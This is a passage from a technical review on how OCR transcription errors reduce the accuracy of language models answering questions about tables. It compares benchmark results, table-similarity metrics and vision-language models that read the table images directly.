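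Alternative readings help most when the table contains a clue that isn't quite enough by itself to correct an error. Suppose the smudged digit is the last one in Freight's 438 and the transcript has 433. The segments now add up to 550, not the printed 555, so there is an error, but it could be in any of the four numbers. If the transcript also recorded that the last digit of 433 might be an 8, the model could try the 8 and find that the total works.

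Kumar and Ré (2011) measured this loss for searches of scanned text in *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS*. In their example, the OCR engine assigns a probability of 0.21 to "F0 rd", with a zero and a space, and 0.12 to the true reading, "Ford". An insurer searching only the most probable readings for claims that mention a Ford would miss this claim.

One test searched scanned acts of the US Congress for a certain kind of reference to the legal code. A search of only the best OCR guesses found 28% of the references and returned no false results. Keeping every alternative let the search find all the references, but only a quarter of its results were right. It also increased the search time from 0.18 to 150 seconds and the storage for a 200-page book from 400 kilobytes to more than 2 gigabytes. When a limited set of alternatives was kept, the search found 76% of the references,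 and 73% of its results were right.

So keeping every reading adds false matches as well as computation. A table pipeline could keep far less, for instance a second reading only for the few digits that the engine recognized with low confidence.

### The data processing inequality

Going from an image to a list of possible readings can lose information, and so can going from that list to a single transcript. Neither step can add any information about what was on the page. This is an application of the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If Y is the correct answer, X the image and Z a transcript made from X alone, then

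I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The best possible answer from a transcript cannot beat the best possible answer from the image, because anyone who has the image can make the transcript and answer from that. The image may offer no advantage if the transcript keeps everything that matters to the question.

*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that, for sorting data into two classes, the best possible classifier's error rate is at least as high on processed data as on the original.

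The result depends on both readers starting from the same image. The transcript may contain information that the VLM's image lacks if the pipeline copies characters directly from a PDF file while the VLM gets only a picture of the page, or if the OCR engine works on a full-resolution scan while the VLM gets a shrunken copy. In either case, the inequality can't be used to rank the two inputs.

Even with identical images, an actual pipeline may read a table better or worse than an actual VLM, because neither is a perfect reader. Processing can discard useful information and still make the rest much easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted text as from the original, but a real reader can learn almost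 nothing from it, so decrypting it creates what they call usable information. OCR similarly creates usable information for a text-only language model, which can't use the image at all.

A VLM can use the picture, but it learned how from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer show that this limit can reverse the ranking. In their setting, each item is a long list of noisy measurements. A classifier learns the average of each class from examples, then assigns a new item to the class with the nearer average. They prove that, for any finite number of examples split equally between the classes, the lists can be shortened in a way that lowers the error rate, as estimated by a formula that is accurate for long lists.

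With 1,000 measurements per item, ten examples per class, and classes far enough apart that the best possible classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time, the formula gives the learned classifier an error rate of about 30%. Reducing each item's measurements to 100 numbers, in a way that keeps the difference between the classes and drops much of the noise, cuts the error rate to about 10%.

Transcription can remove irrelevant detail, such as paper texture, typeface and specks of dust, but it can also lose a minus sign. A VLM that answers from the image avoids losing information in transcription but has to handle the irrelevant detail itself. Only testing both approaches on the same tables can show which problem matters more.

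## Measuring how much accuracy transcription costs

To measure how much OCR errors reduce accuracy, a tester can ask a language model the same questions twice, once with the OCR transcript and once with a reference transcript. The reference is a text version of the table that someone has checked or that existed before the image. The model, prompt, table format and scoring stay the same, so the difference in accuracy comes from errors in the OCR transcript.

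Suppose a test with 100 questions comes out like this:

| | Right with the OCR transcript | Wrong with the OCR transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the reference transcript | 62 | 18 |
| Wrong with the reference transcript | 3 | 17 |

The model got 80 answers right with the reference transcript and 65 with the OCR transcript, so transcription lowered the score by 15 points. This is the net result of 18 answers becoming wrong and 3 becoming right. A misreading can produce a right answer by luck, and language models often give different answers from run to run. Running the model twice on the reference transcript shows how much of the change comes from this variation.

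The 17 questions that the model got wrong both times are harder to interpret. The OCR software may have misread the evidence cells for some of them, but the model would have failed anyway, so those misreadings did not lower its score. They would lower the score of a better model that could answer the same questions from correct text.

The formula from the previous section shows the size of this effect. With S again the chance that all the evidence is right and in place, and r and h the chances of a correct answer when it is and when it isn't, accuracy is r with the reference transcript and S × r + (1 − S) × h with the OCR transcript. Subtracting one from the other gives

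cost = (1 − S) × (r − h)

Suppose the OCR software damages the evidence for 30% of the questions. A strong model that answers 90% of questions correctly with good evidence and 10% with bad evidence loses 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. A weak model that answers 5% correctly with good evidence and 2% with bad evidence loses 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.9 points, on the same transcripts. A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean good OCR or a weak model, and readers can't tell which if a report gives only the drop.

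The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the questions. *TALENT* (2025) criticizes existing tests such as TableVQA-Bench for mostly covering straightforward recognition and extraction, and results on simple lookups are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost to transcription in long sums.

The two transcripts also need the same format. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, language models answered questions about tables less well from Markdown than from HTML or LaTeX, apparently because Markdown doesn't support merged cells. If the reference were in HTML and the OCR transcript in Markdown, errors caused by the format would be counted as OCR errors.

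Even a careful test compares the model's accuracy on one transcript with its accuracy on another, so it misses any error caused by information that both leave out. For example, if a report shades its unaudited figures and neither transcript records the shading, the model will fail questions about which figures are unaudited with either transcript, and the test will show no loss of accuracy from transcription.

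### MMTab and the losses of 2024

In *Multimodal Table Understanding*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on MMTab, a collection of table images. They took tables stored as text in 14 public datasets and used scripts to draw each one in the style of a web page, a spreadsheet or a Markdown document, so every image had a correct transcript. To get the OCR transcripts, they ran the images through PaddleOCR's table recognition model.

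Two language models answered from the transcripts. They were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a general model, and TableLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on tables in text form. Zheng and colleagues examined how OCR accuracy affected results on four of the datasets. TABMWP contains maths problems with small tables, TabFact has statements to check against Wikipedia tables, WTQ has questions about Wikipedia tables, and HiTab has questions about tables with several levels of headers.

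| | TABMWP | TabFact | WTQ | HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cells per table | 14 | 84 | 164 | 191 |
| Cells that OCR read correctly | 75.35% | 51.48% | 27.09% | 11.05% |
| TableLlama, correct text | 12.98% | 82.55% | 31.63% | 64.71% |
| TableLlama, OCR text | 11.09% | 44.54% | 12.49% | 13.51% |
| TableLlama's loss in points | 1.89 | 38.01 | 19.14 | 51.20 |
| Llama 2, correct text | 17.88% | 4.32% | 4.26% | 1.21% |
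| Llama 2, OCR text | 16.35% | 4.21% | 3.91% | 0.77% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that TableLlama's loss grows as OCR accuracy falls. This holds when the loss is measured as a share of the score with correct text: 15% on TABMWP, 46% on TabFact, 61% on WTQ and 79% on HiTab. It doesn't quite hold in points. TableLlama lost twice as many points on TabFact as on WTQ, even though the OCR text was better on TabFact, because its score with correct text was higher there.

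Comparing these four datasets can't isolate the effect of OCR accuracy, because they also differ in other ways. The tables get bigger as OCR accuracy falls, from 14 cells to 191. TableLlama was also trained on TabFact and HiTab but not on the other two, so its scores with correct text were highest on TabFact and HiTab and had the most room to fall.

A more serious problem is that the correct-text scores for TabFact, WTQ and HiTab came from earlier papers, while Zheng and colleagues ran the OCR condition with their own prompts, which asked for the answer in a particular data format. TableLlama seems to have performed poorly with unfamiliar instructions. On InfoTabs, another set of statements to check, it scored only 2.85% with correct text. The prompts may therefore have caused some of the three large losses, but this doubt does not apply to the small loss on TABMWP.

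Llama 2's scores hardly changed because it failed on correct text too, so they are almost useless for measuring the effect of OCR. Guessing at random between true and false would get about half of TabFact right, so a score of 4% means that the model usually didn't give a usable answer. The paper also lists Llama 2's two TabFact scores in opposite orders in different places. On TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, Llama 2 scored higher with OCR text (5.27%) than with correct text (3.62%).

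TableLlama scored 13.51% on HiTab, keeping about a fifth of its score, which is surprisingly good when only one cell in nine was right. If a question needs a figure and two headers, and each has an independent 11% chance of being right, all three will be right about once in 700 tries. Errors probably clustered in certain tables, and some of the wrong cells were still usable, since typical errors included a missing first or last letter.

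Zheng and colleagues also trained a VLM, Table-LLaVA, on MMTab. They trained it first on 150,000 examples of converting table images to text, then on 232,000 examples of question answering and other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.78% on TABMWP, 59.85% on TabFact, 18.43% on WTQ and 10.09% on HiTab. It beat TableLlama with OCR text on all but HiTab. The HiTab images averaged 3,194 by 870 pixels, and Table-LLaVA had to shrink every image to 336 by 336, so much of the text must have been illegible.

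### A test with an almost perfect reader

The weak-model problem disappears if the answering model makes almost no mistakes of its own. Bradley, Roman and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *SynFinTabs*, using 100,000 artificial financial tables. They generated each table as a web page and took a screenshot, so they had the correct text and position of every word.

Their model, FinTabQA, takes the words of a table with their positions and marks where the answer begins and ends. All the questions are lookups, such as the value of a certain row for a certain year. They tested it on 10,000 tables, with one question for each, and changed only the source of the words:

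| Source of the words and positions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| EasyOCR with default settings | 75.27% |
| EasyOCR with tuned settings | 95.87% |
| Correct words and positions | 99.98% |

With correct input, the model made about two mistakes in 10,000. Transcription with EasyOCR lowered accuracy by 24.7 points with the default settings and 4.1 with the tuned ones, so five sixths of the loss under the default settings came from the configuration. Testing only those settings would have suggested that EasyOCR was unfit for the task.

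The scoring gave the model no credit for locating an answer that the OCR engine had misread, so h was close to zero. With r near 1 and h near 0, the accuracy lost to transcription is almost the same as 1 − S, the share of questions whose evidence didn't survive, which few other tests measure so directly.

The tables were easier than real ones because they were sharp screenshots with simple layouts. Bradley and colleagues also wrote 100 questions about 50 real tables from British company accounts, and FinTabQA answered 89% of them correctly with the tuned OCR settings. They didn't test it on these tables with the correct text in place of the OCR output, so we can't tell how many of the 11 errors came from OCR.

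Bradley and colleagues gave the same 100 questions to GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, which answered from the images. It got 76 right, and in 22 of its 24 mistakes it left out the parentheses around a negative number. They then added two sentences to the prompt, telling it that the image held financial data and that it should report parentheses and minus signs. The score rose to 94. Changing the wording can move a score by far more than the 4.1 points lost with tuned OCR, so both runs of a substitution test need identical prompts.

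### Faulty references and strict scoring

*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison on historical books and newspapers in English, French and German. The material is running text, so the numbers don't apply to tables, but the results show two ways the measurement can go wrong.

An overly strict scoring rule hides the accuracy lost to transcription, as a weak model does, because nearly every answer fails with both corrected and raw OCR text. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters tends to answer in full sentences, but exact-match scoring accepts only the bare answer. Under that rule, its English score fell from 0.34% with corrected text to 0.27% with raw OCR text. When Piryani and colleagues checked only whether the response contained the right answer, the score fell from 59.3% to 52.0%.

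The reference can also contain errors. Native speakers rated the German answers an average of 1.59 out of 5 for correctness, and Piryani and colleagues attribute this low score to OCR errors left in the supposedly corrected text. Even with that text, none of the six models found the expected answer to more than 18% of the German questions.

Most of the English reference text had a similar weakness, because GPT-3.5 had produced it by correcting OCR output. Across all the English questions, the language model Gemma 2 scored 4.0 points lower on raw text than on corrected text. On the 513 questions whose text people had corrected by hand, it scored 11.9 points lower. The documents differed too, so the quality of the reference text may not explain the whole gap. Still, errors in the reference text lower the score against which the OCR transcript is compared, so the measured loss of accuracy from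 transcription is too small.

On those 513 questions, Piryani and colleagues also had Gemma 2 correct the raw text before answering. Exact matches rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%, so automatic correction is a poor substitute for a checked reference.

### Replacing only the characters

A substitution can also be partial. In *Tables Decoded*, Rajput, Kudale and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with two main parts. DELTA turns a table image into text, and TARQA, a language model trained on DELTA's output format, answers the questions. DELTA uses one model to locate rows and columns, another to identify merged cells, and an OCR engine to read the characters.

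To find DELTA's weakest step, the supplement to *Tables Decoded* kept the structure that DELTA had predicted and replaced the text in each cell with the correct text. The scores use TEDS, a measure of how closely two tables agree in structure and content, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Table collection | Predicted structure, OCR text | Predicted structure, correct text |
|---|---|---|
| FinTabNet (financial reports) | 55.9 | 91.2 |
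| PubTabNet (medical articles) | 53.0 | 87.8 |
| PubTables-1M (medical articles) | 54.8 | 86.8 |
| FinTabNetQA (financial questions) | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| TORQUE (Hindi documents) | 63.6 | 83.5 |

DELTA scored 44 points below perfect on FinTabNet. Misread characters account for 35 of those points and structure errors for at most 9. In one example, the structure alone scored 95, but the full score was 19 because the text was garbled, with "Loyalty Services" read as "Loynlty_Sertutes".

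This finding comes from one pipeline with an old-fashioned OCR engine. EasyOCR, which DELTA used, had already beaten the older Tesseract on most of the collections (55.9 against 41.5 on FinTabNet). The finding also concerns similarity to the correct table, not the accuracy of answers drawn from it. A language model might recover "Loyalty Services" from the garbled version, while a single shifted header lowers the TEDS score only slightly and can make every lookup in the table wrong. To show which kind of error causes more wrong answers, researchers would need to repeat the swap and ask questions about the resulting tables, first with correct text in the predicted structure and then with OCR text in the correct structure.

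### How far newer transcribers have closed the gap

Real systems often have to find the right table among many documents before they can answer. OHRBench, the benchmark in *OCR Hinders RAG*, covers this step. It has 8,498 questions about 1,261 documents, and 2,364 of the questions depend on a table. The researchers transcribed all the pages with six systems. They then measured how much of the necessary text a search retrieved, how well a language model answered when given the right page, and how well search and answering worked together.

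These are the results for table questions. They are averages over two search methods and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, and the answer scores give partial credit for overlapping words:

| Source of the transcript | Search | Answering from the right page | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference transcript | 69.6 | 46.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.8 | 42.1 | 31.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 57.7 | 41.8 | 31.0 |
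| MinerU | 48.5 | 39.3 | 28.5 |
| Marker | 57.8 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
| GOT | 41.0 | 28.5 | 22.9 |
| Nougat | 32.7 | 22.9 | 18.4 |

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general VLM from early 2025, transcription lowered the answering score by 3.9 points and the whole system's score by 3.5. The search score fell by 9.8 points, but this overstates the harm to search. The score compares the retrieved text with the correct evidence character by character, so a misread number lowers it even when the search found the right passage.

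The questions probably favour the reference transcript a little. GPT-4o wrote them from the reference text, so no question could depend on something that only the image showed. The researchers also discarded questions that language models couldn't answer reliably from correct evidence.

OHRBench is still good evidence of progress, because it uses the same questions and answering models for every transcription system. The drop in answering scores due to transcription shrinks from 23.1 points with Nougat to 17.5 with GOT, a specialised model from 2024, and 3.9 with Qwen2.5-VL. Nougat's developers built it for academic papers, so newspapers and legal documents put it at a disadvantage, but GOT, a general OCR model, did not have this problem.

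The loss from transcription is small on OHRBench but can be larger on other datasets. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 13 points on sums from Hamdi and colleagues' dental estimates when it worked from its own transcripts, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.3 points on Anvari's receipts when it worked from the output of PaddleOCR, a conventional engine. The difference is partly because small models scored only 46.0 on OHRBench even with perfect text, so they had fewer points to lose. The losses are 8% of the score with correct text on OHRBench, 14% on the dental sums and 16% on the receipts.

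So a loss of about 4 to 13 points is more realistic for VLM transcribers from 2025 than the 51-point loss on HiTab, which is a poor guide to current systems. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better on clean pages. The kind of document and question still matters a lot, since Qwen3-VL-32B is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-72B and lost more.

### Character error rate, TEDS and GriTS

A substitution test needs questions with known answers, which take time to write. Most comparisons of document parsers instead use a score of how closely the transcript matches the reference. Whether this score predicts answer accuracy depends on how it counts errors.

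The simplest score is the character error rate. It treats the table as one long string, so it doesn't distinguish a misread character from a correctly read one in the wrong cell.

TEDS, short for tree edit distance-based similarity, includes the structure. The scoring program turns each table into a tree, with the table at the top, its rows below and the cells below the rows. It then finds the cheapest set of edits that makes the two trees equal. Adding or removing a cell costs 1. Changing the text in a cell costs between 0 and 1, namely the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text. If d is the total cost,

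TEDS = 1 − d / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

GriTS, or grid table similarity, treats two tables as grids, lines up their rows and columns, and compares each pair of matching cells. GriTS-Top compares only how the cells span rows and columns, while GriTS-Con compares their text. GriTS-Con scores each pair by finding the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, then dividing twice its length by the combined length of the texts. When both grids have the same number of cells, the final score is the average over all cells.

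The profit table from the annual report, for example, has 5 rows of 4 cells, so its tree has 26 nodes (1 table, 5 rows and 20 cells). It has 86 characters without spaces. Suppose the transcript has 27 where the page has (27). Two of the 86 characters are missing, so the character error rate is 2.3%. For TEDS, the cell needs 2 edits out of 4 characters, so d = 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/26 = 98.1%. For GriTS-Con, the shared sequence is "27", so the cell scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, and the average over 20 cells is 98.3%. All three scores rate the transcript as nearly perfect, but it gives the wrong profit for Repair.

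Other changes to the same table show that the scores can even rank a harmless difference below a harmful one:

| Change in the transcript | Character error rate | TEDS | GriTS-Con | Change in Repair's profit, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (27) becomes −27 | 2.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | +41 (correct) |
| (27) becomes 27 | 2.3% | 98.1% | 98.3% | −13 (wrong) |
| (27) is skipped and the row moves left, with a blank at the end | 4.7% | 92.3% | 87.5% | +17 (wrong) |
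| The HTML tags of the four header cells differ | 0% | 84.6% | 100% | +41 (correct) |

Writing the loss with a minus sign preserves its meaning, but it gets the same TEDS score as dropping the sign and a slightly lower GriTS-Con score. The lowest TEDS score in the table goes to a transcript with no errors, whose HTML uses ordinary cell tags where the reference uses header cell tags. A scoring program can avoid that penalty by making the tags uniform first.

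In a larger table, the same error lowers TEDS less but does as much harm to answers about the affected cell. With 200 cells, losing the parentheses would lower TEDS by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Do these scores predict answers?

The published results suggest a loose connection between transcription error and answer quality. OHRBench measures the edit distance between each page's transcript and its reference, a metric related to character error rate. Marker and GOT had similar distances, 0.28 and 0.27, but Marker's transcripts lowered scores on table questions by 8.2 points and GOT's by 17.5. InternVL2.5-78B also had a distance of 0.28, but its transcripts lowered scores by only 4.2 points. The distance covers whole pages, including ordinary text, which probably weakens the connection for tables. The connection held at the extremes, where Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest distance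 (0.18) and the best answers, and Nougat had the highest distance (0.34) and the worst answers.

Piryani and colleagues' historical texts show a similar mismatch. The median character error rate was lower in French (4.4%) than in English (8.3%), but when the models were given raw text instead of corrected text, their scores for containing the right answer fell more in French (19% to 22%) than in English (8% to 15%). French answers were longer on average (3.1 words against 2.1), which gives errors more chances to affect them, and the flaws in the English reference may have hidden some of the drop in English.

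An error rate measured on one collection is a poor predictor of the accuracy loss on another. It is more useful for detecting large differences between systems on the same pages.

### Using a language model as the judge

In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) tried to measure more closely what a reader would care about. They collected 518 tables from the output of various parsers and asked three people to compare each one with the original, rating from 0 to 10 how well it preserved the values, the headers and the links between them. They then calculated the correlation between automatic scores and the average human rating, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

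Among the rule-based scores, GriTS-Con and TEDS had the highest correlations, at 0.70 and 0.68, while others were as low as 0.56. The alternative was to use a language model as a judge. It compared the parser's table with the correct one, listed up to five of the worst errors, and gave a score from 0 to 10. With the open model Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correlation was 0.93, and judging 1,000 tables cost 18 cents. Even the weakest of eight judges, a small Mistral model, reached 0.76.

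Much of the advantage seems to come from ignoring harmless differences. The parsers often wrote "N/A" for a dash, repeated a merged header in each column, or left formatting commands in a cell. TEDS and GriTS treat all of these as errors, but their scores hardly changed when a parser dropped a minus sign or turned 1.12 into 112, because only one character was lost. The prompt mattered less than one might expect, as Gemma 4 still reached 0.91 with a single sentence asking for a rating.

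The human ratings were not fully independent of language models, because Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged possible differences to help the raters find small errors in big tables. As a judge, it had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.94, perhaps partly because of these hints. Horn and Keuper argue that the effect is small because Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the hints, came within 0.02 of it. But the hints could still have favored all the model judges by leading people to notice the same errors that any language model would detect. The best model judges also agreed with one another more closely than the human raters did.

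Horn and Keuper used Gemma 4 to rate 21 parsers on 451 tables from scientific papers, which they placed in new PDF pages. The parser MinerU2.5 and the VLM Qwen3-VL-235B both had a TEDS score of 0.78, but their ratings from Gemma 4 were 6.49 and 8.43 out of 10, respectively. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating, 9.55. The tables all came from scientific papers and the pages were clean and digital, so the ranking may not hold for company accounts or scans.

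Horn and Keuper also did not test whether the judge's scores predict correct answers. A correlation of 0.93 with human ratings shows that the judge can identify a well-preserved table, but it rates the table without reference to any question. A table with one lost minus sign among 100 otherwise correct cells may reasonably get a high rating, yet any sum that includes that cell will be wrong. The marked facts that He and colleagues used for financial documents are closer to the information needed to answer a question, but someone has to decide in advance which facts matter.

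Average ratings also don't show how a parser fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini had nearly the same average, 7.02 and 7.14. Sonnet often left out a table and reproduced the others almost perfectly, while GPT-5 mini's ratings were mostly between 5 and 8. Sonnet's omissions are often safer for a pipeline, because GPT-5 mini's faulty tables look complete and the language model would answer from them.

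## Comparing pipelines with vision-language models on the same tables

A substitution test shows how much accuracy a pipeline loses to transcription, but not whether a VLM would do better. A VLM also loses accuracy when it reads a table from an image instead of from correct text, so the better system is the one that loses less.

Three kinds of comparison bear on this, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

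Some studies ask a model the same questions about a picture of a table and about a correct transcript of it. The difference in accuracy shows how much the model loses by reading from the picture. These studies don't use OCR software, so higher accuracy with the transcript doesn't mean that a pipeline would also do better than a model reading the picture.

Other studies compare the image with OCR text as input, which is the choice someone building a system faces. The result depends on the OCR software as much as on the VLM.

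The remaining comparison is between direct answering and two-pass reading. The VLM reads the table in both, so the result shows whether writing out the table helps.

If the same model does all the answering, simple subtraction connects the three. Writing each accuracy as the name of its input,

transcript − image = (correct text − image) − (correct text − transcript)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by reading from the image, and the second is the accuracy lost in transcription. The pipeline is more accurate when the first is larger.

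### TableVQA-Bench

*TableVQA-Bench* (Kim, Yim and Song, 2024), an early test, provides every number needed for this subtraction. It contains 1,500 questions about 894 table images. Half of the questions are about Wikipedia tables in the site's own styling. The rest are split evenly among questions about Wikipedia tables redrawn in random styles, true-or-false statements, and questions about tables from the annual reports of large US companies. The test includes the redrawn tables because a VLM may have seen the original pages in training.

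GPT-4V answered from the images, and GPT-4 answered from the correct HTML. In the two-pass test, GPT-4V wrote the HTML and GPT-4 answered from that. Google's Gemini Pro models were run through the same three tests.

| | VLM, from the image | Two passes | Language model, from correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, original styling | 42.5% | 45.2% | 68.1% |
| Wikipedia, random styling | 52.0% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
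| True-or-false statements | 68.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| Company reports | 79.6% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| All questions, GPT-4 models | 54.5% | 60.7% | 75.5% |
| All questions, Gemini Pro models | 38.3% | 48.6% | 66.1% |

For the GPT-4 models, reading from the image lowered the score by 21.0 points and transcription lowered it by 14.8, so two-pass reading scored 6.2 points higher. A substitution test alone would have shown only the loss from transcription errors. Someone might reasonably have dropped the transcript on that evidence, which would have lowered the score by another 6.2 points.

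Some of the 21 points may be unrelated to images, because GPT-4V and GPT-4 were separate models and GPT-4 may have been better at answering questions. GPT-4 also wrote the company-report questions from the HTML, which probably made them easier for it. The scoring for those questions ignored units, accepting "128" for "128 million", so omitting "million" from a transcript did not lower the score.

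Two-pass reading helped least on the Wikipedia tables in their original styling, which GPT-4V transcribed poorly, with a TEDS score of 64.0 against 89.7 for a specialised table recogniser. Kim and colleagues didn't test a language model on the questions using the specialised system's transcripts, so the best pipeline available in 2024 may have been better than their results suggest. On the company reports, GPT-4V transcribed better than the specialised system, scoring 72.6 against 52.0.

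These scores are outdated as a measure of model quality, but the arithmetic still holds, and so does the warning about changing the answering model along with the input.

### Image against correct text

Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, dealt with that problem by testing seven VLMs alongside the language models inside them. One pair had 72 billion parameters, and the other six had 4 to 12 billion. Each VLM answered from images and from text, while its language model answered from text only.

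They took 1,600 questions from six existing datasets and sorted them into four equal groups by table size and by whether the question needed a lookup or reasoning. A table was big if its image had more than 2 million pixels and its text more than 288 tokens, and small if it was below both limits. They left out tables above only one limit. They also removed any question that one of the models could answer without seeing the table, or could guess from the table without the question, which left 84% of the total.

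These are the exact-match scores, with averages for the six smaller pairs:

| Model and input | Big tables, reasoning | Big tables, lookup | Small tables, reasoning | Small tables, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, text | 29.2 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, image | 46.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, text | 46.8 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 88.1 |
| Small language models, text | 14.0 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 46.2 |
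| Small VLMs, image | 8.9 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 45.5 |
| Small VLMs, text | 20.2 | 48.1 | 27.8 | 63.5 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that images are the more effective input for the 72B pair, but nearly all of the VLM's advantage came from its being a better answering model. With images, it beat the language model with text in all four groups, by 15 points on average (first two rows). It did almost as well when given text (68.6 on average, third row) as when given images (69.2). Zhou and colleagues suggest that its extra training on images and text together made it better at table questions in general.

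These results suggest that someone who already has a good transcript would do much better giving it to a VLM, without the picture, than to the VLM's plain language model.

The image raised the large VLM's score on reasoning about small tables by 6.4 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because VLMs are trained on many visual reasoning problems, but didn't test this.

The small VLMs did better with text than with images in every group. The gap was widest on lookups in big tables, where they scored 48.1 with text and 19.9 with images. Even the small language models, which were weaker at answering, beat the small VLMs given images on big tables. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to small VLMs' difficulty with large images.

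### The FRES rule

Zhou and colleagues used these results to derive a rule called FRES (feature-based table representation selection) for choosing the input to a small VLM. A table counts as big if it exceeds either of the two limits, and big tables go in as text. Small tables also go in as text if the question is a lookup, but as both text and image if the question needs reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tested FRES with two VLMs, Pixtral 12B and Table-LLaVA 7B, on four sets of questions. They report an average gain of 10 points over always supplying both inputs. Almost all of that comes from Table-LLaVA, which did badly whenever it got an image and gained 19 points on average, while Pixtral gained 1.1. Compared with always supplying only text, FRES gained about 2.4 points with either model. That is a modest gain, particularly since the rule has to sort questions into lookups and reasoning,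 which Zhou and colleagues did partly with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.

Among 200 examined questions that Pixtral got wrong under the rule, no choice of input would have produced the right answer in 65% of cases. In about 10%, the image alone would have worked, but FRES never selects that option.

The bigger limitation is that all the text in this study was clean because it came from the datasets rather than from OCR, so the study doesn't test error propagation. FRES uses text mainly for big tables, and for a scan that text would have to come from a transcriber. On MMTab, the collection that supplied most of these tables, OCR read the big ones worst. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that OCR might fail on big tables. Using text for big tables is therefore good advice when the spreadsheet is available, but the study hasn't tested it for readers who have only an image.

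### Newer models

Recent models lose much less accuracy than GPT-4V did when they read tables from clean images instead of text. *TABVERSE* rendered each of its tables as an image in three styles and supplied the matching text in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. On 700 questions, GPT-5.2 averaged 55.1% from images and 57.6% from correct text, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.3% and 65.4%.

The TABVERSE scores look low partly because the researchers had these same two models answer questions from the images, then picked equal numbers of questions that the models mostly got right and mostly got wrong. This selection makes the scores a poor guide to performance on ordinary tables and could have somewhat distorted the gap between image and text. The scores also look low because answers had to match exactly.

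On real scans, Hamdi and colleagues still found a sizeable gap for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model of similar age. It answered 73.2% of questions about dental estimates correctly when given the images and 83.4% when given correct HTML.

*ChemArgus* (2026) made a similar comparison with newer frontier models, but on chemistry problems rather than tables. It showed the figures either as images or as text descriptions written by the benchmark's creators. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher with the images, while GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower. A chemist's description may also point the model to what matters in the figure, which an accurate transcript of a table wouldn't do. Still, some frontier VLMs seem to read images as well as text, but the models differ too much to say this of all of them.

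*TokenSwap* (2026), another general test, compared models' performance on plain text with their performance on a mixture of text and images. Models that reason at length before answering scored an average of 10.1 points lower on the mixture, while other models often scored more than 15 points lower.

None of these figures measures performance on OCR transcripts. But if a model loses no accuracy by reading tables from images, a transcript can at best match the image, and every error in the transcript counts against the pipeline.

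### Image against OCR text in business documents

In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at the software company SAP ran the comparison with actual OCR output. They used about 1,000 business documents in many languages, one set from supply chains and one from finance. Each model had to fill in a form rather than answer questions. The form had fields such as the delivery date and a list of line items, each with its quantity, unit and material number. The line items come from tables, so the task is fairly close to table reading, although the scores also cover fields elsewhere on the page.

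The same model received either the page image or text from SAP's own OCR engine, which the company rates above competing products. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the two sets. Two of the averages printed in the paper don't match the scores behind them, so they are recalculated here:

| Model | Image | OCR text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | +4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | +2.7 |
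| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3 | 73.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 72.1 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 72.8 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6 | 68.3 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 73.2 | −6.0 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | −10.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | −20.0 |

These models scored between 66 and 75 with text from a good OCR engine, and between 50 and 77 with images. The choice of model therefore mattered much more when the models read the images directly.

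The small differences at the top of the table are less reliable than they look, because their direction changes between document sets. With images, Gemini 1.5 Pro did 8.9 points better on the supply-chain documents but 3.4 points worse on the financial ones, while Gemini 2.0 Pro did 2.4 points worse on the supply-chain documents and 3.8 points better on the financial ones. Shen and colleagues reasonably conclude that OCR may not be necessary for powerful models, but showing that images are better than OCR text for such models would take more than two sets of documents.

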